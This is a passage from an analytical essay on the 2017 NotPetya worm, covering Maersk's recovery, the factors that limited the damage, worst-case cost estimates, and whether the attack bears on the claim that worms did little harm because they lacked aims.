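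The first option was to create a new directory. Technicians were already reinstalling the computers, so they could have connected them to it as they went. But it would have been difficult to decide what each of nearly 80,000 employees and more than a thousand applications needed permission to do. Sekurak's *Jak ransomware skutecznie przejął setki kontrolerów domen na świecie w jednej firmie?* (2020) quotes a blog post in which Ashton recalls that Maersk often gave programs' accounts extra rights "to make things work", and that several applications shared the same account. Working out which permissions each program needed would have taken a lot of trial and error.

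The other possibility was to decrypt one of the destroyed controllers. Microsoft's method was too slow for 49,000 laptops, but Maersk needed only one of its roughly 150 controllers. CrowdStrike exploited a mistake in NotPetya's encryption that might also have made it possible to decrypt one. But Banks does not say when Microsoft succeeded, and it is unclear whether anyone tried the method on a controller. Even slight damage to the directory's database might have made it unusable.

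If Banks is right about the four weeks, Maersk would have needed about six weeks instead of two to restore its global applications. If the loss had grown in proportion, it would have tripled to between 750 and 900 million dollars. That would have been about 1.2 per cent of Maersk's assets, the same share that FedEx lost, and far from enough to destroy the company.

The losses could have grown faster than that. Customers who put up with WhatsApp bookings for a week might have moved to another shipping line after a month, and port authorities might have lost patience with the missing customs documents. But Maersk was already taking some online bookings on 30 June, before it had finished rebuilding the directory, and NotPetya had spared its mainframes and Linux servers. The company could evidently do some business without a complete directory, so Banks's estimate of a long delay is more believable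 than Powell's statement that recovery would have been impossible.

The survival of one controller may also have been less unlikely than it sounds. If each of the 150 controllers was offline 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was offline at any moment was 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78 per cent. If each was offline only 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance was about 14 per cent. A few small offices with unreliable electricity probably accounted for most of this chance.

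### Firms that recovered in other ways

Bresman's *Dealing with a Wiper Virus* describes an unnamed Western European manufacturer, with about 10,000 employees, that recovered from the same kind of loss using backup tapes. NotPetya encrypted all its domain controllers and file servers in less than ten minutes, along with the servers that managed its backups. The IT staff rebuilt the backup servers first and then restored the others from tape, which took several days with Microsoft engineers on site.

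Even then the directory did not work at first. Each domain controller numbers its changes, and the others use those numbers to track which changes they still need to copy. A controller restored from an old state can reuse numbers that the others have already recorded, and they then skip its new changes. This happened at the manufacturer, and such errors are hard to find because the system may not report them. Bresman runs a company that sells software for recovering Active Directory, so he has an interest in making the process sound difficult. But his example shows that a firm could lose every controller and still recover without luck if it had kept an offline copy.

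TNT Express recovered more slowly than Maersk. Its business was still below normal in September, more than two months after Maersk had started taking bookings again. WIRED says that TNT needed months to recover some of its data. Other data may have been lost for good. It is not clear whether TNT had also lost its domain controllers, so Maersk's surviving server may not explain the difference. TNT may have had worse backups or older systems that were harder to rebuild.

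Maersk permanently lost data that employees had kept only on their laptops. When they got the machines back, their notes, contacts and family photographs were gone. Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, said that there had been "no data breach or data loss", according to Infosecurity Magazine. He may have meant customers' data or the company's central records.

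## What kept the damage from growing

Even by the highest estimate, 670,000 machines, NotPetya infected only about one in 3,000 of the world's roughly two billion computers. Its makers' choices, defenders, the way the economy works, and chance all limited the damage. The next attacker may make different choices, but the economic limits would still apply to most attackers.

### What the attackers chose

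NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc and did not search the internet for targets, which probably limited the damage more than anything else. It could reach only firms that did business in Ukraine and networks connected to theirs. This also made the outbreak short, as MalwareTech's *Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017) explains. An office network has a limited number of computers, and once a worm has searched them all, it can't spread further. WannaCry, which did search the internet, was still spreading in late June, although most of its copies no longer did any damage.

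NotPetya also restarted each infected machine within an hour, which stopped that machine from spreading it further. According to Neowin, Microsoft's data indicated that this time limit had significantly reduced the spread. The limit can't have saved many machines at Maersk, where NotPetya spread in only seven minutes, but it protected networks that NotPetya had not yet reached, because an infected laptop taken to another office the next morning could not infect anything there.

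The trade publication Security MEA reports Microsoft's view that the worm's limited reach appeared to be "by design". The makers certainly set the time limit on purpose, but not necessarily to spare anyone. They may have accepted a smaller spread so that the worm would destroy data quickly and give victims less time to react.

Much of the victims' equipment and data also survived. NotPetya ran only on Windows, and Idaho National Laboratory reports that Maersk had to replace 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, which leaves about 2,700. The infected machines' hardware still worked, so technicians could reinstall the software. The GRU group behind NotPetya had already caused two blackouts in Ukraine, but ISSP's *Malware used for Massive Coordinated Cyber Invasion in Ukraine*, a technical analysis of the program, describes no component for controlling industrial equipment. These limits barely reduced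 the number of victims, but they made each infection much cheaper to repair. Some companies also reduced their repair costs by keeping offline backups.

### What the defenders did

Microsoft had released the patch against the leaked exploits fifteen weeks before the attack. The day after the attack, researchers at the security company Symantec told eWeek that the patch and NotPetya's way of spreading had both limited the outbreak. They knew of fewer than 150 affected organisations in Ukraine, but the police later confirmed that more than 2,000 companies had been hit.

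The patch did less inside an infected company than Symantec's statement suggests. It helped most where NotPetya found no login it could use. By chance, WannaCry had frightened many companies into installing it the month before.

Divisions between networks mattered more. A login stolen from one company is normally useless at another, and most companies had no connection to an infected network. This protection exists mainly because the economy is made up of separate businesses with their own networks and accounts.

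Barriers within company networks often failed or did not exist. In examples that Halstead and Righetti take from Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm*, NotPetya infected every Windows system in an American hospital network and 70 per cent of the computers at Ukraine's post office, even though post office staff tried to shut the systems down. But these cases became known because they were so bad. A firm whose barriers limited the damage to ten computers had little reason to tell anyone, so we can't estimate from such cases how often barriers worked.

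ISSP also credits antivirus software with a large effect, stating that NotPetya neither spread nor replaced a computer's start-up code if it found certain Kaspersky or Symantec products. Neowin reports that Microsoft found a narrower effect. Symantec's software made NotPetya skip the exploits, but it could still spread using stolen logins, and Kaspersky's made it damage the disk in a different way. Microsoft's account agrees better with the other technical analyses, so antivirus software probably protected fewer machines than ISSP implies.

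Most people who responded during the attack were too late to stop it. Idaho National Laboratory says Maersk did not fully understand what had happened until three days later, after its staff and a local security company had reverse-engineered the malware. The clearest exception was Microsoft, which disconnected Ukraine from its network.

On the day of the attack, Amit Serper, a researcher at the security company Cybereason, discovered that NotPetya looked for a file with its own name in the Windows folder and stopped if it found one. ISSP thinks the makers included this check to avoid infecting the same machine twice. Anyone could protect a computer by creating the file, and some companies announced that researchers had found a "kill switch".

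WannaCry had a kill switch. Each copy looked up a nonsensical web address and did not encrypt anything if the address existed. Seven hours into that attack, a researcher registered the address and disarmed most copies at once. With NotPetya, every computer needed its own copy of Serper's file, as Colon explains in *Security researcher finds Petya vaccine*. MalwareTech called the talk of a kill switch "nothing more than PR" and added that NotPetya had probably finished spreading anyway, so the file probably saved few machines. Responders achieved much more afterwards by shortening the time that companies had to work without their systems.

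### Manual work and competitors

Maersk kept moving cargo while most of its office computers were unusable. According to its chairman, volume fell by only 20 per cent. He had a motive to make his employees look good, but the company's total loss, about 0.4 per cent of its assets, also suggests that it kept most of its business going.

Maersk's customers could also ship goods with another line or by air. Nobody has measured how much business competitors took over from infected firms, and the best evidence is indirect. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most, so alternatives probably reduced the losses of the others.

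Companies employed people who could do the work without their usual software, and competitors had spare capacity. Neither of these limits on the damage depended on anything the GRU did or on computer security. But the competitors could help only because most of them still had working computers.

### How much was luck?

The most famous piece of luck was the survival of a domain controller in West Africa. Losing it would have delayed Maersk by up to four weeks and, if the damage grew in proportion, cost the company another 500 to 600 million dollars. If Maersk's customers had again lost four times as much as the company did, the worldwide total would have risen by 2.5 to 3 billion dollars. That is a large increase on a total of about ten billion, but far too small to bring it to a hundred billion.

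Maersk was also unlucky that an administrator accessed its Ukrainian server the day before the attack. Otherwise, it might have lost only its Ukrainian computers and not needed the surviving controller.

### A simple model

The limits affected different parts of the total. Some reduced the number of machines NotPetya disabled, some reduced the cost of each one, and others reduced the losses of companies that were never infected:

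damage = machines disabled × cost per machine + spillover losses

Suppose that NotPetya disabled 500,000 machines, that each disabled machine cost its owner 4,000 dollars on average, and that spillover losses were 8 billion dollars. These round numbers are illustrative, but they fit the roughly 2 billion dollars that infected companies reported and the usual total of 10 billion. The table shows what happens when one or more of the three numbers rises tenfold.

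| Change | Infected firms' losses (billion dollars) | Spillover losses (billion dollars) | Total (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Ten times the machines | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Ten times the cost per machine | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Ten times the spillover losses | 2 | 80 | 82 |
| Ten times the machines, spillover in proportion | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Ten times the machines and the cost of each, spillover in proportion | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

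The total is most sensitive to spillover losses, which are also the part we know least about. Even a tenfold increase in infections does not bring the total to 100 billion dollars unless the losses of uninfected companies grow too.

The trillion dollars in the last row is unrealistic because the factors affect one another. A worm that destroys machines quickly makes each infection expensive but has less time to spread. Halstead and Righetti point out that a company may have to stop work once it has lost 10 per cent of its computers, so losing the other 90 per cent adds less damage. Technicians can also reuse a repair method, so cleaning 100 million machines need not cost a hundred times as much as cleaning one million. And if a factory's own computers are down, a late delivery of parts costs it little extra.

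Other interactions make damage grow faster than the size of the attack. Suppose ten shipping lines each carry 10 units of cargo and could each carry 11. If one stops, the other nine can carry 99 of the 100 units, leaving 1 behind. If three stop, the other seven can carry 77, leaving 23 behind, so three times as many failures strand 23 times as much cargo.

A wider attack could also have left companies short of help with repairs. Maersk borrowed specialists from companies that NotPetya had not hit and bought laptops from local shops. If ten times as many companies had needed both in the same week, each would have waited longer.

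### The 100-billion-dollar estimate

Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes could have made WannaCry and NotPetya far more damaging. They estimate that a worst-case version of either, released in 2017, could have cost on the order of $100 billion. They are interested in this because AI might help future attackers avoid mistakes in their code, or help people who want broader destruction than the GRU apparently did.

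Halstead and Righetti begin their case with the limits that the attackers could have removed. WannaCry's makers included a kill switch, and NotPetya's makers kept it from spreading across the internet. Both worms also used flaws for which a patch already existed. Halstead and Righetti say the patch came out one to two months before the attacks, but for NotPetya the gap was more than three months, so companies had more time to protect themselves than that estimate implies.

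The two researchers compare four ways of estimating the damage.

| Method | Damage (billion dollars) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for another 2 to 13 hours | 6–3,900 | Infections keep doubling and each costs the same |
| The whole world suffers as Ukraine did | 408 | Every country loses 0.5 per cent of its output |
| A worm destroys 5 per cent of all computers | 25 | Each costs 500 dollars to replace, and there are no other losses |
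| Scenarios from Lloyd's, the London insurance market | 85–193 | A worm disables about 30 to 73 million computers |

The WannaCry calculation starts from about 230,000 infections after seven hours and assumes the number keeps doubling every 1.2 hours. Infections would then reach 444 million after another 13 hours, slightly more than the number of computers that ran a vulnerable version of Windows. Halstead and Righetti do not believe this result, because they expect the spread to slow as the worm runs out of new machines and defenders disconnect or patch the rest.

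WannaCry may already have been slowing. At 1.2 hours per doubling, infections grow about 57-fold in seven hours, so the worm would have had to start on about 4,000 machines. MalwareTech thought it had probably started on a few hundred, in which case it must have doubled faster at first.

The second method relies on the Ukrainian finance minister's unverified figure. It also assumes that a worm could hit every country as hard as NotPetya hit Ukraine, where about 80 per cent of businesses used M.E.Doc. No tax program is used by that share of businesses worldwide, so a worldwide attack would have needed a different way into their networks.

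The replacement estimate contains an arithmetic error. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, and at 500 dollars each they would cost 50 billion dollars, not 25 billion. The 5 per cent also appears to be Dmytro Shymkiv's "guesstimate", which according to UNIAN covered only government and business PCs. Halstead and Righetti apply it to all the world's computers, including those in homes. But they leave out lost business, which was probably the larger part of the damage from NotPetya.

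In all three scenarios that Lloyd's published in 2019, a worm arrives by email, spreads through a company's network when an employee opens it, and then sends itself to the contacts it finds. The mildest scenario affects 250,000 companies and costs 85 billion dollars, of which 59 billion is direct losses, mostly from interrupted business, and 26 billion is losses passed on to others. Halstead and Righetti consider this the closest match to a worst-case WannaCry. They conclude that the damage could approach 100 billion dollars but not go much higher.

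Lloyd's assumed that the worm would infect about 15 per cent of the computers at a typical affected company, which looks low beside what NotPetya did to Maersk or the Ukrainian post office. It also assumed that the worm needed somebody to open an email, which WannaCry did not. The scenarios put total damage at 2,600 to 2,800 dollars per infected computer, compared with about 17,000 dollars in Halstead and Righetti's estimate for NotPetya. The scenarios have more infected computers than NotPetya but a lower cost for each, so the two differences partly cancel out in the total.

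An older estimate is of similar size. Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004) describes a paper in which the computer scientists Weaver and Paxson considered a well-funded attacker who wanted damage rather than fame. They speculated that a plausible worst-case worm could do at least $50 billion in direct damage by attacking widely used Windows services with a highly destructive payload. Their estimate doesn't rely on the disputed figures from Ukraine, but it depends on its own assumptions.

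### Would the other limits have held?

If NotPetya had searched the internet for targets, the patch would have mattered more, because the worm would have had to rely on its exploits to enter each new company. But the patch alone would not have confined it. Many computers were still vulnerable, judging by the blocked WannaCry infection attempts that Kryptos Logic recorded, although some may have been counted more than once under different addresses. NotPetya could also often take over a company's network after entering a single unpatched machine.

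The restart within an hour would also have slowed a worldwide outbreak. At WannaCry's pace, with infections doubling every 1.2 hours, each infected machine infects about 0.58 others per hour (ln 2 / 1.2). If every machine stopped within an hour, it would infect fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak would die out. NotPetya spread much faster inside a company, so hundreds of machines might have searched the internet at the same time and kept the outbreak going. Still, changing where the worm searched might not have been enough to produce the worst case.

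Defenders would also have had more warning of an attack that spread from company to company than of one that arrived through M.E.Doc's update server. Firms in countries the worm had not reached could have disconnected their networks for a day, as Microsoft disconnected Ukraine. That would have been expensive, but less expensive than losing the machines.

A worm that disabled ten times as many machines as NotPetya therefore seems plausible for 2017. In the simple model, it would have caused 28 billion dollars in damage if spillover losses stayed the same and 100 billion if they rose in proportion. Halstead and Righetti's figure is a reasonable worst case, but the phrase "modest changes" understates how many limits would have had to fail together.

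### Has better security lowered the risk?

Halstead and Righetti think similar worms might do less damage today. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and most of the computers NotPetya infected ran Windows 7. Microsoft's *A worthy upgrade*, a review of the large ransomware outbreaks of 2017, describes protections in Windows 10 against NotPetya's main methods, including one that can prevent malware from reading logins from memory. Modern security software also checks for suspicious behaviour, such as a computer suddenly contacting hundreds of others, so it may detect a new worm.

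Microsoft reports that Windows 7 machines were 3.4 times as likely as Windows 10 machines to encounter ransomware from June to November 2017. An encounter means that security software detected or blocked the ransomware, so the comparison does not show how often each system became infected. Microsoft was also promoting Windows 10 and had an interest in making the difference look large. People who still used Windows 7 may also have been less careful in other ways.

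Speed remains a problem. During the Bad Rabbit ransomware outbreak in October 2017, Microsoft's automatic analysis identified the program 14 minutes after first encountering it. Detection that fast could have helped companies that NotPetya reached later in the day, but Maersk lost its network in seven minutes.

Exploits as powerful as EternalBlue have become harder to build. Halstead and Righetti say an attacker would now probably need to combine three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone. But in a Google database of previously unknown flaws that attackers had used, they found about five exploits or combinations this powerful in 2025, compared with about one a year from 2020 to 2024. They used an AI model for the analysis and call it preliminary. The increase might reflect better detection as well as more attacks.

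They use a range of 10 to 150 billion dollars for the damage from a worm released today. The upper end comes from the Lloyd's scenarios, and they describe it as a rough upper bound. So although it is higher than their estimate for 2017, it doesn't mean they expect more damage now, and they argue that security has improved.

### Would 100 billion dollars be a catastrophe?

Damage of 100 billion dollars would have been about 0.12 per cent of world output in 2017, or eleven hours' worth. Even the 408 billion dollars calculated from Ukraine's losses would have been less than two days' worth. Many companies might have failed, and some people might have died because hospitals could not treat them in time. But losses of that size would not cause a lasting collapse of society, and they would fall far short of Steinhardt's threshold for a catastrophe, which is the death of at least 1 per cent of humanity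 within a decade.

Ukraine recovered from losses of at least that proportion, but it could buy computers and get expert help from countries where nearly everything still worked. If every country had been hit as hard in the same week, they would all have competed for the same equipment and technicians, and recovery would have taken longer.

A dollar total also leaves out the order in which things fail. Ten billion dollars of damage to companies that make snacks and cosmetics is a nuisance for most people, but the same amount of damage to power grids, water supplies and hospitals could kill many, particularly if technicians needed electricity and telephones for repairs. Halstead and Righetti estimate only economic damage, so their figure of 100 billion dollars doesn't rule out such a catastrophe. NotPetya is little evidence either way, because its makers built it to destroy data on Windows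 computers, and most of the systems needed for repairs kept working.

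## Whether NotPetya refutes the claim that worms did little harm because they had no aims

NotPetya had a hostile state behind it and still did bounded damage, so hostility cannot have been the only thing missing from earlier worms. But those worms may still have done little harm because nobody was using them to do more, even if other limits would have held them back anyway. How much NotPetya counts against the claim depends on how much its aim added to the damage and how good a test the attack was.

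### Infections and damage

Halstead and Righetti give the number of infected systems for sixteen of their seventeen worms. Even if NotPetya infected 670,000 systems, at least eight other worms infected more. The last column of the table gives ten billion dollars divided by the number of infections, which is what each infection would have had to cost on average for the worm to do that much damage.

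| Worm | Systems infected | Apparent aim | What it did | Cost per system for a total of 10 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | about 50 million | perhaps destruction, perhaps showing off | corrupted documents | 200 |
| Conficker (2008) | about 10 million | money | built a network of captured machines | 1,000 |
| NotPetya (2017) | about 670,000 | destruction in Ukraine | made disks and documents unreadable | 15,000 |
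| MyDoom (2004) | about 500,000 | perhaps particular targets, perhaps money | flooded chosen websites with traffic | 20,000 |
| WannaCry (2017) | about 230,000 | money | encrypted files | 43,000 |

ILOVEYOU infected about 75 times as many machines as NotPetya. If it had also done about 15,000 dollars of damage per machine, as NotPetya did, the total would have been 750 billion dollars, more than 2 per cent of world output in 2000. Economists would have noticed a loss that large, so NotPetya almost certainly did far more damage per machine. But ILOVEYOU would have matched NotPetya's total at 200 dollars a machine, which a technician's visit and an afternoon of lost work could easily cost. NotPetya was among the costliest worms, but we can't be sure it was the costliest.

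Better damage figures would settle the matter, but hardly any exist for the older worms. Johansmeyer's list puts the damage at 65 billion dollars for SoBig, a worm that distributed spam, and at 67 billion for MyDoom. The MyDoom figure would come to 134,000 dollars per infected machine, about nine times the figure for NotPetya, although MyDoom did not destroy data. Johansmeyer himself is sceptical of such numbers. He uses the highest estimate where sources disagree, because he wants to show that even then cyber risk is lower than many people think. Many of the early estimates came from consultancies that did not explain their methods and may have had reasons to exaggerate. One source puts the damage from the 1999 Melissa worm at more than a billion dollars, while the figure in its maker's plea agreement is more than 80 million.

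The infection counts are also unreliable. Halstead and Righetti give SoBig more than one million infections in one place and tens of millions in another. The list also includes only worms that someone claimed cost more than $800 million, so it omits any destructive worm that failed.

### What the aim added

WannaCry is the closest match to NotPetya. It came out a month earlier and used the same exploit, but its operators apparently wanted money. Halstead and Righetti's best guess is that it did about one billion dollars of damage, or 4,300 dollars per machine, less than a third of NotPetya's damage per machine. They base this guess on a published estimate that WannaCry cost English hospitals and specialist clinics 6 million pounds. A government estimate for the health service was 92 million pounds. If WannaCry's cost to the world economy were the same percentage as its cost to the health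 service's budget, the two estimates would imply worldwide totals of 4.4 billion and 68 billion dollars. At the higher total, WannaCry would have done about twenty times as much damage per machine as NotPetya.

We can't tell from the numbers whether NotPetya or WannaCry did more damage per machine. The way the programs worked gives a better reason to expect that NotPetya did. WannaCry mainly targeted data files, which some victims managed to decrypt, whereas NotPetya usually stopped the whole computer from starting.

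But the destructive payload explains only part of NotPetya's cost. Infected companies reported losses of about two billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars for each of 670,000 machines. Most of the rest was spillover loss, which depended much more on whether the victim was a shipping line than on how thoroughly the program wrecked its disks. The GRU was probably indifferent to the foreign victims. If so, its aim explains the damage in Ukraine much better than the damage to Maersk's customers.

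The version of the no-aims explanation that concerns the operator's aim predicted that most of the harm would fall where the operator wanted it. Most of the infected machines were in Ukraine, but most of the money was probably lost elsewhere. A worm's damage can evidently grow well beyond what its operator intended, so an operator's limited aims don't guarantee that the worm will do little harm.

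NotPetya's makers were also more capable than most earlier worm writers. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks to write, Sasser two person-months and MyDoom eight person-months. They think NotPetya and WannaCry each took at least a person-year of work by people with the skills of a state agency. Comparing NotPetya with ILOVEYOU therefore mixes the effect of the aim with the effects of skill, corporate victims and an economy that depended much more on computers. The aim probably made each infection more costly, but nobody can say by how much.

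### An aim limited to Ukraine

A defender of the no-aims explanation can answer that the GRU was not trying to cause a worldwide catastrophe, so its failure to cause one does not refute the explanation. The operators chose a Ukrainian point of entry and a program that did not search the internet for targets, which is good evidence that they mainly wanted to hurt Ukraine.

NotPetya's operators had access to software that about 80 per cent of Ukraine's businesses used, and they had spent months preparing. They showed no sign of wanting to spare Ukrainian victims. Yet Ukraine lost somewhere between 0.5 and 3 per cent of a year's output, and its government and banks resumed work. If a hostile state with that much access could easily wreck a country with a worm, we would expect Ukraine to have fared much worse in 2017.

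NotPetya is good but not decisive evidence against the claim, because the GRU may not have wanted to wreck Ukraine either. The operators stopped delivering NotPetya after little more than three hours, and nobody outside the group knows why. They also didn't use it to cut the power, as the same group had done in each of the two previous winters. The GRU wanted to do serious damage and did, but nobody has seen what happens when an attacker with a state's means wants to do as much harm as possible.

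Halstead and Righetti's estimates suggest why such attackers are rare. They divided possible attackers into five classes. For each class, they estimated the chance that at least one member would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if able to, and the chance that a randomly chosen member could develop an exploit as powerful as EternalBlue within a year.

| Attacker | At least one would be willing | One chosen at random would be able to develop the exploit |
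|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | 99% | about 0% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 85% | 0.1% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 6% |
| State team of 100 | 4% | 33% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3% | 95% |

The willingness figure for hobbyists is high partly because there may be about a million of them, and only one needs to be willing. Halstead and Righetti have high confidence in their willingness figures for both kinds of lone hacker, but low confidence in those for the three kinds of team. They also surveyed four experts and thirteen people with strong records in forecasting competitions. For the largest state teams, the experts' median estimate was 35 per cent and the forecasters' was 5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the table.

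If the table is roughly right, the people who can build the most important tool rarely want broad destruction, and those most likely to want it can't build the tool. This supports the more careful form of the no-aims explanation, that the same people have seldom had both the wish to do very great harm and the means to do it. NotPetya fits this, since the GRU had the means but apparently had a narrower aim.

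### A program that could not change course

NotPetya's operators had an aim, but the program only carried out instructions. The operators could adjust their plans before the release, but once NotPetya was inside Maersk, nobody was choosing its next step. The attack is therefore consistent with the claim if "aims" means the program's own aims.

One possible reply is that people can supply the judgment a program lacks. In July 2025, hackers entered a Ukrainian grain logistics company's network through an employee's email, and a group called UAC-0099 later handed the access to Sandworm. According to The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion*, the intruders could run commands, browse files and take screenshots for two months before Sandworm destroyed data on 17 September. They could study the network and change their approach when something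 failed. No destruction beyond that company has been reported.

The reply shows that an intelligent attacker inside a network does not automatically cause a disaster. It doesn't cover a program with its own aim, because human attackers are slow and few. Neither attack is much evidence about a program that could attack hundreds of companies in an afternoon and devise new methods as it went. NotPetya could attack that many but couldn't devise new methods, and the people inside the grain company could devise them but had to work on one company at a time.

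Epidemics are also a problem for the view that self-copying things are harmless as long as they have no aims. They are on Steinhardt's list of catastrophes, and germs have no aims. Germs do change as they spread, because the variants that infect people best leave more copies. A defender of the view could say that this process has the same effect as an aim, but then the ability to adapt explains the harm, and the word "aim" adds little.

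### One case, and the worms before it

NotPetya is a single attack, so it cannot establish a general law. Some earlier worms add a little evidence, because destructive aims and weak defences coexisted for years without a catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine worms that individuals released for destructive reasons from 1998 to 2005. Defences were poor for most of that time. Microsoft introduced regular patching only in 2003, and the share of Windows XP users with current updates rose from 5 to 90 per cent after the company changed the default settings in 2004.

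ILOVEYOU is arguably a better counterexample to the no-aims explanation than NotPetya in one respect, because it corrupted documents and reached tens of millions of machines in many countries. But its maker's motive is uncertain, and the program took two weeks to write, so its limits may reflect those of its maker more than those of worms in general. NotPetya is the only worm on Halstead and Righetti's list with both a clearly destructive aim and a powerful state's resources.

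### Sandworm's attacks after 2017

Sandworm's later attacks provide more cases. In February 2018 the group disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a wiper that spread through the organisers' network and disabled every domain controller. Staff restored most critical services before the ceremony ended, although they had to rebuild the network.

The group's next large campaign came with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Hours before the invasion, a program called HermeticWiper began destroying data on hundreds of machines in Ukrainian organisations. The Hacker News' *New DynoWiper Malware Used in Attempted Sandworm Attack on Polish Power Sector* (2026) lists it among Sandworm's programs. In April the group tried to cause another blackout but failed. In October it attacked logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland and disguised the operation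 as ransomware, as it had with NotPetya, according to UNIAN's *Исследование ESET*.

The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, affected far more people. On 12 December 2023 about 24 million subscribers lost service, and some air-raid sirens stopped working. Illia Vitiuk, who led cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, said the attackers had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers after months inside the network. He was fairly confident that Sandworm was responsible. Kyivstar restored its services within about a week. Losing phone service for a week during a war can lead to deaths, but the attack did not bring down other operators or the country's economy.

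Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia’s Sandworm* reports that Sandworm hit energy, heating and water facilities in ten Ukrainian regions in March 2024, apparently to add to the effect of missile strikes. From April to September 2025 the group used several wipers, including Zerolot and Sting, against government bodies and against energy, logistics and grain companies, according to an ESET survey cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Deploys New Wiper Malware in Ukraine*. ESET investigated more than ten destructive incidents involving Sandworm in 2025, nearly all of them in Ukraine.

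The main exception was in Poland. On 29 and 30 December 2025, attackers targeted two combined heat and power plants and a system for managing electricity from wind and solar farms. At one energy company, they tried three versions of a new wiper, DynoWiper, and all three failed. LineaEDP's *Il gruppo Sandworm colpisce un’azienda energetica in Polonia con DynoWiper* reports that ESET's security software blocked them. This is ESET's account of its own product, but the Polish government also said the attack had failed. ESET attributes it to Sandworm with only medium confidence, and Poland's national response team did not consider the evidence conclusive.

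In May 2026 ESET reported that Sandworm had stepped up its destructive activity over the winter, using several new wipers in Ukraine. In its summary for April to September 2026, ESET reported that Russia-aligned groups were still operating mainly there, but did not name Sandworm.

For most of these attacks, nobody has published how many machines were hit or how much the damage cost. ESET could not establish whether the attack on the grain company had interrupted the company's work, according to Reuters' *Russia-linked hackers used decentralised network in Ukraine cyberattack, ESET says*. A country at war has good reasons to keep its losses secret, and ESET sees more of what happens to its own customers than to anyone else. But Ukraine could not have hidden a collapse of its banking system or its food supply, so we can be confident that the damage was bounded, though we don't know how large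 it was.

### Did Sandworm hold back?

These attacks are not strong additional evidence, because they were not cases in which the group released a worm like NotPetya and something stopped it. At the grain company, the attackers used SDelete, a legitimate Microsoft tool for erasing files, and launched it through a mechanism that runs commands on all the computers in a company's network. In Poland, they placed DynoWiper in a folder that the victim's computers shared. Neither method let the program spread from one company to another.

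Halstead and Righetti write that Russia has not deployed worms since NotPetya, which is a little too strong. The Olympic wiper spread through the organisers' network by itself, and ESET found that HermeticWiper came with a component that copied it to other machines on a local network. But none of the reported attacks after 2017 spread uncontrolled across many companies and countries, and in most of them Sandworm chose its victims one by one.

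Halstead and Righetti suggest that Russia may have become less willing to use worms because of the backlash when they harm countries outside the conflict. They also mention that Russia may lack the technical capacity or may prefer to save its most powerful exploits for espionage. Neither of these last two explanations seems sufficient. NotPetya spread mostly with stolen logins, so the GRU could build something similar without a new EternalBlue. But it would need another way into many companies at once, and it is hard to find software as widely used as M.E.Doc with an update server as badly protected.

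Fear of a backlash can't be the whole explanation either, because the group has attacked companies in Poland, a member of NATO. Perhaps it is willing to attack a foreign company it has picked, but not to release a program that spreads to companies it hasn't picked. Criminals have had a similar reason for caution. Conficker, for example, spread so much further than its makers intended that it became "too hot to use".

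Sandworm may also have found that worms are a poor weapon in the war in Ukraine. It can now choose a target that matters to the Ukrainian economy, wait for a useful moment and destroy data without the risk of hitting Rosneft again. Russia also has missiles and drones, which are more reliable for stopping a power station. Halstead and Righetti list both considerations among the reasons states seldom release destructive worms, although they also expect worms to be more attractive during active conflict. The war has so far given little support to that expectation.

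The attackers' choice therefore probably explains much of the limited spread, though better defences and fewer opportunities may have contributed. This makes the later attacks weak evidence about worms but better evidence about hostile operators. Sandworm has spent years trying to weaken Ukraine's economy and demoralise its people, during a war in which Russia had little reason for restraint, yet its attacks have remained a series of local disasters. Supporters of the no-aims explanation might attribute NotPetya's bounded damage to Russia's half-hearted hostility in 2017, but that would not easily explain why the damage stayed local after 2022.

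### Luck

Luck both limited and increased NotPetya's damage in 2017. At Maersk, for example, a power cut saved the company's directory, but an administrator's badly timed visit to its Ukrainian server had helped NotPetya spread through the network. No accident is known to have kept the damage at ten billion dollars and prevented a catastrophe.

A single attack can still mislead us even if nothing unusual happened in it. Suppose that an attack of this kind has a 90 per cent chance of costing 10 billion dollars and a 10 per cent chance of costing a trillion. Its average cost is then

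0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 billion dollars.

Somebody who sees only one such attack will probably see damage of 10 billion and underestimate the average by a factor of eleven. Studying what happened at Maersk can't rule out this error. The only way to do so is to ask what would have had to go wrong for the damage to be a hundred times greater. Several limits on NotPetya would have had to fail together, so a 10 per cent chance looks too high for that program on that day. This reasoning applies less to the next worm, whose makers might remove some of those limits on purpose.

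### How far should the case change anyone's mind?

A numerical example shows how much depends on what the no-aims explanation predicted. Suppose somebody starts with even odds between two hypotheses: that lack of aims explains the small harm worms have done, and that other limits suffice whatever anyone wants. (Both could be true, as with the car, but treating them as rivals keeps the arithmetic simple.) If lack of aims is the explanation, a worm with a hostile state behind it should be dangerous, so this person gives it a 40 per cent chance of a bounded outcome. If other limits suffice, the chance is 90 per cent. After learning that the damage was bounded, the probability that lack of aims is the explanation becomes

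(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.20 ÷ 0.65 = about 31 per cent.

This is a real loss of confidence, but far from a refutation. Now suppose the person remembers that the state was mainly interested in Ukraine. Lack of aims for worldwide destruction would then make a bounded outcome likely too, perhaps 80 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 ÷ 0.85 = about 47 per cent.

NotPetya then hardly changes the probability. If the explanation concerns only the program's own aim, both hypotheses predict bounded damage equally well, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. The table also shows what the same person should have concluded if NotPetya had caused a catastrophe.

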